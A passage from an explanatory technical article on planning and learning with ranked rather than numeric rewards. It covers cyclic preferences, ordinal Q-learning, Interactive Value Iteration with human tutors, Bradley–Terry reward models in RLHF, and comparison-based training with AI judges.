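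*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) restores dynamic programming for quantiles of total reward by making the quantile level τ an argument of the value function. The planner computes the best achievable quantile for every combination of state, time and τ, instead of one value per state. Like adding up rewards along each history, this method requires numeric rewards.

### Comparing policies directly

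A designer might hope to avoid choosing either a reference or a τ by comparing policies with each other. One policy would be better than another if a reward drawn at random from it beat one drawn from the other more often than the reverse. Weng considered this rule in 2011 and rejected it because it can produce cycles. In his example there are five levels and three count vectors:

| Level | N | N′ | N″ |
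|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (best) | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| r2 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| r3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| r4 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| r5 (worst) | 49 | 0 | 0 |

N beats N′ when N draws r2, which happens 51% of the time. N′ beats N″ when N″ draws r4, which also happens 51% of the time. N″ beats N in two cases: when N″ draws r1 (49%), and when N″ draws r4 and N draws r5 (0.51 × 0.49, or 24.99%). N″ therefore beats N 73.99% of the time, so each of the three loses to one of the others more than half the time.

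Randomly mixing the policies solves this problem. A mixture of about 92% N′ and 4% each of N and N″ wins at least as often as it loses against each of the three. But a designer might find it odd to choose among policies by lottery when none is acceptable on its own.

Complete preferences without cycles do not guarantee an optimal policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories of finite length. They call a policy optimal if it is best from every history that can occur. In their counterexample, an action counts as good if the process is certain to begin in a particular way, and as bad otherwise. At the start, that beginning is only one possibility, so the best plan avoids the action. Once the beginning has occurred, the best plan takes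 the action, so no policy is best from both histories.

Colaço Carr and colleagues call the missing condition consistency. If one lottery is at least as good as another, and both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions, the first mixture must be at least as good as the second. They prove that complete, transitive and consistent preferences guarantee a deterministic optimal policy, which a planner can find by working backward. Numeric rewards aren't necessary, since a rule that uses one goal only to break ties on another is also consistent. The median violates consistency, as the reversal in Weng's example with s and s0 shows. His theorem still holds because it guarantees an optimal policy from only one starting state.

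### Learning from ranked rewards

Direct comparison reappears in methods for agents that must learn how the world responds to their actions. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, replace the value with a count vector D(s, a). After the agent receives level ri and reaches state s′, where its preferred action is a′, the update is

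D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α [ei + β D(s′, a′) − D(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the correction. To choose an action, the agent converts the vectors into shares and computes how likely a reward drawn from each action is to beat one drawn from each alternative, counting a tie as half a win. It picks the action with the highest average.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent follows Policy A. Taking action b once and then returning to A gives rewards that are 50% big, 37.5% small and 12.5% nothing. These beat A's small rewards with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375, or about 69%, so the agent switches to b. If the agent instead follows Policy B, action b beats a single use of action a 65% of the time, so the agent keeps using b. The method therefore ends up with Policy B even if the small reward is worth nearly as much as the big one.

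Averaging gives each action a single score, so the resulting preferences can't form a cycle. But the score depends on which other actions are available, so those actions act as a reference point that nobody deliberately chose. If Weng's three vectors belonged to three actions in one state, their average chances of winning would be 39% for N, 50% for N′ and 61% for N″, and the agent would choose N″. If N were unavailable, the agent would switch to N′, even though N was not its choice.

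Zap and colleagues tested the method on two small benchmarks: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a jointed arm. On CartPole, ordinal Q-learning reached the maximum score of 200 sooner than the standard method. On Acrobot, both methods succeeded about 30% of the time after 10,000 attempts. With neural networks in place of tables, both succeeded nearly every time after 1,000 attempts, while the standard method with altered rewards succeeded only 60% of the time. The table-based ordinal version took roughly one and a half to two times as long to run.

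The altered rewards were a weak test of robustness to badly chosen numbers. Zap and colleagues subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and then divided by 100, which keeps the gaps between rewards in proportion. Such a change can affect the results only because the attempts end, or because the learning algorithm is sensitive to the scale of its inputs.

*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) applies the same average win probability to a planner that simulates many continuations before choosing an action. The standard version averages the rewards of these continuations and is known for "cowardly" play in video games. If a jump usually leads to progress but occasionally to death, the few deaths can make its average reward lower than that of standing still. The ordinal version jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than not.

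Joppen and Fürnkranz compared six programs on seven games, each with four limits on the number of simulated moves. The ordinal planner had an average rank of 1.9, against 3.1 for the standard one, though it did worse in some settings of the deadlier, more random games. Its scoring step took 3 to 20 times as long, and the limits on simulated moves didn't account for this extra time. The standard planner used one particular numeric scale, which gave equal thirds of the range to lost, unfinished and won games. They acknowledge that another scale might have improved its results.

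Larger tests have had mixed results. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents in six environments, including CartPole and Acrobot, using only comparisons of everything that followed from a given step. In a simulated moon landing, the agents scored 262, against 252 for a similar method with numeric rewards. On Acrobot, the scores were almost identical but varied too much to show that the methods were equivalent. With a simulated running robot, the basic comparison method scored 1,481 and an improved version scored 2,196, while PPO, a widely used method with numeric rewards, scored 4,488.

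Yu also proves that when neither the environment nor the agent's later choices involve chance, the comparisons rank actions in the order of their true values. When outcomes are random, the comparisons can favor the wrong action. An action that gives a reward of 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise beats a certain 0 nine times out of ten, although its average reward is −1.1. The tree search that jumps over deadly gaps would also choose this action, and it could not learn from a ranking of the three outcomes that the loss is twenty times the gain.

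## Asking for comparisons instead of setting numbers

People who can't put numbers on rewards can often still say which of two collections of rewards they prefer. In 2013 Weng and Zanuttini introduced Interactive Value Iteration, a planning method that uses such comparisons. The planner starts with only the ranking of the rewards and queries a tutor, a person or program that compares collections of rewards. It learns about the reward values only as far as it needs to find the best policy.

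### How the planner decides when to ask

Ordinary value iteration finds the best plan for one step, uses it to find the best plan for two steps, and continues until an extra step hardly changes the values. The interactive version does the same with count vectors. In each round it computes a vector for every state and action: the reward received now, plus β times the expected vector of what follows. To choose between two actions with vectors N and N′, it goes through up to three stages:

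1. It checks whether one vector dominates the other, in which case the ranking alone settles the matter.
2. If neither does, it checks whether earlier answers settle it. A linear program finds the smallest possible value of (N1 − N′1) u(r1) + ... + (Nn − N′n) u(rn) over all reward values that fit the ranking and the answers so far. If this minimum is zero or more, N is at least as good as N′ whatever the true values are. Otherwise the planner swaps the vectors and tries again.
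3. If the comparison is still open, it asks the tutor. Her answer becomes a new linear constraint on the reward values and may settle later comparisons too.

In the two-state example, the big reward is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, so the only unknown is the small reward's value x, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The table shows the vectors for state 1 in the first three rounds.

| Round | Action a | Action b | a is at least as good when |
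|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | never, since b dominates |
| 2 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1.25, 0, 0.25) | x ≥ 0.75 |
| 3, if a won round 2 | (0.25, 1.5, 0) | (1.25, 0.25, 0.25) | x ≥ 0.8 |
| 3, if b won round 2 | (0.625, 1, 0.125) | (1.4375, 0, 0.3125) | x ≥ 0.8125 |

The first question, in round 2, is whether half a big reward and one small reward are better than one and a quarter big rewards and a quarter of nothing. Both sides include half a big reward, so the question reduces to whether getting the small reward for certain is better than a 75% chance of the big one.

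If the tutor says no, x is at most 0.75. The thresholds in later rounds move toward 0.8 and stay above 0.75, so the planner chooses Policy B and asks nothing more. If she says yes, the planner asks a second question in round 3, with an 80% chance instead of 75%. Her answer determines the policy, because the threshold stays at exactly 0.8 from then on. A single question at 0.8 would have been enough, but the planner finds that threshold only by working through shorter plans.

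### How many questions it takes

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, but it can still be large. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) gives three ways to ask fewer questions.

One way to ask fewer questions is to compute the vectors for all actions before asking anything. If one action beats two others, the planner doesn't need to ask which of those two is better. Another way is to ask the most informative question first. One version draws 5,000 sets of reward values that fit the answers so far and picks the question that splits them most evenly. A third way is to tolerate small mistakes early on. The planner treats one vector as better than another if it could be worse by only a small margin, and shrinks this margin toward zero in later rounds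 so that it can correct early errors.

They tried these on two practical problems. In one, a controller divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes, which gives 90 states and 10 actions. In the other, a system prompts a person with dementia through a task such as handwashing and is meant not to be too intrusive. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs.

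| | Servers | Dementia care |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Most informative question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Small early mistakes allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

On random MDPs with 300 states and ten reward levels, the number of questions fell from about 120 to about 40. The number of levels affected this count much more than the number of states did. Ten levels leave eight values to find, and five yes-or-no questions can locate one value to within about 3% of the scale. Forty questions could therefore have located all eight values one at a time, though with no guarantee that the resulting policy would be close to optimal. An experimental version that holds questions back for three rounds needed only about 25 questions on a problem with 50 states, but its set of candidate vectors grew rapidly.

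All the tutors in these experiments were simulated. Gilbert and colleagues argue that comparing collections is much easier for people than stating values, which is plausible for the two questions above. With a discount factor of 0.95, however, each collection can contain up to 20 discounted rewards, spread in fractions over ten levels. These tests don't address whether people can compare such lists reliably, which remains an open question. They do go further than earlier work on Weng's two ordinal criteria, which nobody had yet evaluated experimentally, as Gilbert and colleagues, including Weng, noted in 2015.

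### When the tutor makes mistakes

A single wrong answer can permanently mislead the planner. Suppose x is 0.85, so Policy A is better, but the tutor mistakenly answers no to the first question. The planner then chooses Policy B and stops asking. No later answer can contradict the mistake, because the planner only asks questions that earlier answers leave open.

Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, also from 2013, allow for such errors. Their agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either, so it learns count vectors by trial and error, much like the ordinal Q-learning described earlier. They describe the tutor with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If N is worth d more than N′, the tutor prefers N with probability

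1 / (1 + e^(−cd)),

where c measures her precision. At c = 0 she answers at random, and as c grows she approaches perfect reliability. For any given c she errs most often on close calls. With c = 10 and x = 0.85, she answers the first question correctly 73% of the time. If x were 1, she would do so 92% of the time.

The agent chooses the reward values that make all the answers so far most probable. It then resamples the answers many times and refits the values each time to get a confidence interval for each value. For a new comparison, it computes the highest and lowest probabilities of preferring N that these intervals allow. If both are on the same side of one half, the agent relies on the model. Otherwise, it asks the tutor and refits the values.

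On random MDPs with 100 to 500 states, the agent sent no more than a fifth of its comparisons to the tutor, and the share rose with the number of reward levels. Since the agent compares actions throughout a run of 100,000 steps, even a tenth could mean thousands of questions. When the agent relied on the model, its estimated values differed on average by less than 1% of the largest reward from those of an agent that always asked. But Weng and colleagues don't report how often their simulated tutor erred, and they treat the agent that always asks as equivalent to one that knows the true rewards, which is correct only if the tutor never errs. The experiment therefore shows that the model can replace most of the questions, but gives little evidence of how well it works when the tutor makes mistakes.

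### Reward models and the size of a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, uses the same formula. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score each response so that differences in score predict the choices. Interactive Value Iteration starts from levels the designer has assigned, whereas a reward model has to learn how good each response is from the comparisons. This saves the designer work, but the network may base its scores on the wrong features.

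The tutor compares collections of rewards, so her answers show how much of one reward makes up for another. But a person who compares single outcomes in the two-state example can only repeat the ranking, that big beats small and small beats nothing.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. No algorithm can always find the model that its developer would prefer if its only data is which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error while another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model gives the better response to two of the three prompts, although the first is far more valuable. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat training as choosing which of a model's existing strategies to use for each prompt. They show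 that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the result can be worse than the best achievable result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one option is from how often people choose it, so it is unreliable when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, show that if the model's assumptions hold and the choice probabilities are known, inverting the formula gives the exact difference between two rewards. With c = 10 and x = 0.85, a tutor who fits the model would choose the big reward over the small one 82% of the time, and x could be calculated from that figure. But a sensible person would choose the big reward every time, and the model would then put no upper limit on the difference. Whitfill and Slocum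 make the same objection, noting that nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

Their remedy is to ask for numbers. Five people said how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The labelers didn't actually pay, and the first model was trained to predict stated amounts, so the result mainly shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the choices lack.

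### Graded answers

As a compromise, people can use ranked phrases, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", to say how much better one response is than another. Developers have usually assigned numbers to these phrases by hand. Llama 2, for instance, used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers instead. Their model divides the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade, and training adjusts the thresholds between intervals together with the scores.

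Graded answers can settle some trade-offs without gambles. If a designer says that big is much better than small but small is only slightly better than nothing, x is below 0.5 and Policy B is better. If she says the reverse, x is above 0.5, which doesn't settle the choice because the threshold is 0.8.

On a standard test of reward models, the method made 282 errors, while a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data made 433. The average margin of an error also fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but this is harder to interpret because the two models' scores may be on different scales, and the new method penalizes large thresholds, which tends to shrink its scores. The results were closer against methods that set the numbers by hand, with its best version having the highest average on that test in three of six combinations of model and dataset. The top grade also has no upper limit, so a response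 can be "significantly worse" because of either a serious flaw or a catastrophe.

Comparisons, graded or not, also don't show whether both responses are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over ranked ratings and can also learn from labels of "good", "normal" and "bad". Adding the labels changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. The labels mainly tie the ratings to an absolute standard, much as Weng's neutral level does.

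### Training without a reward model

Yu's method uses no reward model. It runs several attempts from the same starting point and, at certain steps, compares what happened from then on in each attempt still running at that step. Actions followed by better outcomes than the others become more likely. Yu proves that, on average, this works like a standard training method, except that it replaces the total of later rewards with a win rate, which is the chance of beating another running attempt minus the chance of losing to it.

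This explains the method's mistake with the gamble described earlier. The gamble's average is −1.1, but its win rate against a certain 0 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training moves toward it. Yu's judges see only the outcomes of single attempts. Weng and Zanuttini's planner could avoid the mistake because it would show the tutor the whole gamble, and the tutor could weigh the rare loss against the frequent gain.

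Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons gave a score of 2,371 on the simulated running robot, close to Yu's improved version but still far below PPO. On the moon landing task, it scored 205, against 262 for the basic comparison method, and the reward model could account for only about 70% of the comparisons.

Labeling errors on near-ties, the kind the Bradley–Terry model predicts, did little harm. When Yu flipped about a quarter of the labels at random, the basic method's score on the moon landing fell from 262 to 70. When he concentrated a similar number of errors on near-ties, the score fell only to 258.

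Most of these labels came from the simulator's own numeric rewards, so the experiments don't show that the method works where nobody can write such rewards down. Yu therefore also tested two AI models as judges of landing attempts. The models agreed with the numeric reward 65% and 66% of the time when they compared two descriptions directly, but only 57% and 55% of the time when they scored each description from 0 to 10.

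Some of the disagreement was due to the reward. The judges often differed from it on attempts that ran out of time. In 76% of these, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The instructions to the judges didn't mention that condition.

### Errors that a ranking cannot repair

With Interactive Value Iteration, the designer doesn't have to choose values for the levels, but she must still assign a level to every state and action. Weng and colleagues concede that ordinal feedback is "certainly not" easier to give in every case. They give an example where it is easier: a doctor can readily say that a patient is in a critical condition or doing well but would hesitate to put a number on it.

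The server problem has 900 combinations of state and action. Drago and colleagues point out that ranking such combinations by comparison amounts to sorting them. Sorting 900 items without ties takes about 7,500 comparisons in the worst case, so the 66 questions about values add little work. In practice a designer would write a rule to assign the levels, which is much quicker, but the rule can be wrong.

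Ranking the rewards may also require the designer to settle the same trade-offs that the comparison questions are supposed to resolve. In the dementia-care problem, the reward combines progress, delay and the intrusiveness of the prompt. To rank the possible combinations, a designer must decide whether a long delay without a prompt is better or worse than quick progress after calling a caregiver. The simulation avoided this difficulty by generating numeric rewards first and deriving the ranking from them.

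If the designer gives a step the wrong reward level, the tutor's answers can't correct the mistake. Suppose she wrongly labels the unpaid step in state 2 as a small reward. Policy B then dominates Policy A, so the planner chooses it without asking any questions. Even when the planner does ask questions, it treats the ranking as certain and never asks whether a higher level is better than a lower one. For example, a robot's operators might answer every question about safe and dangerous zones correctly and still lose the robot in a minefield that someone had marked as safe.

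Comparing whole histories can help when single steps are hard to rank. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, gives the example of navigation, where it may be easier to say which of two routes is better than to rank individual moves. He shows that a ranking of enough sufficiently different histories can replace a ranking of rewards. But the planner still reduces each history to counts of the reward types the designer defined, so it can't represent a concern that those types leave out. If the operators also want the robot to avoid disturbing nearby residents, and no reward type reflects this, the planner will treat two routes with the same counts as equally good even if one disturbs residents more.

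A judge who sees a fuller description can account for requirements that the numeric reward omits. Yu tested this in the moon-landing task by requiring the lander to come down on the left half of the pad, which the numeric reward ignores. Among attempts that didn't crash, agents trained on the original reward landed on the left half 52% of the time, and agents trained on an AI judge's comparisons did so 99% of the time. But the agents trained on the AI judge's comparisons landed successfully in only 27% of all attempts, compared with 92% for agents trained on error-free comparisons. The judge was close to guessing when two attempts had failed about equally badly, and most attempts early in training fail.

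In an earlier version of this test, the descriptions left out the lander's speed and whether its legs were touching the ground. The judge therefore couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact, and every agent crashed in every attempt.
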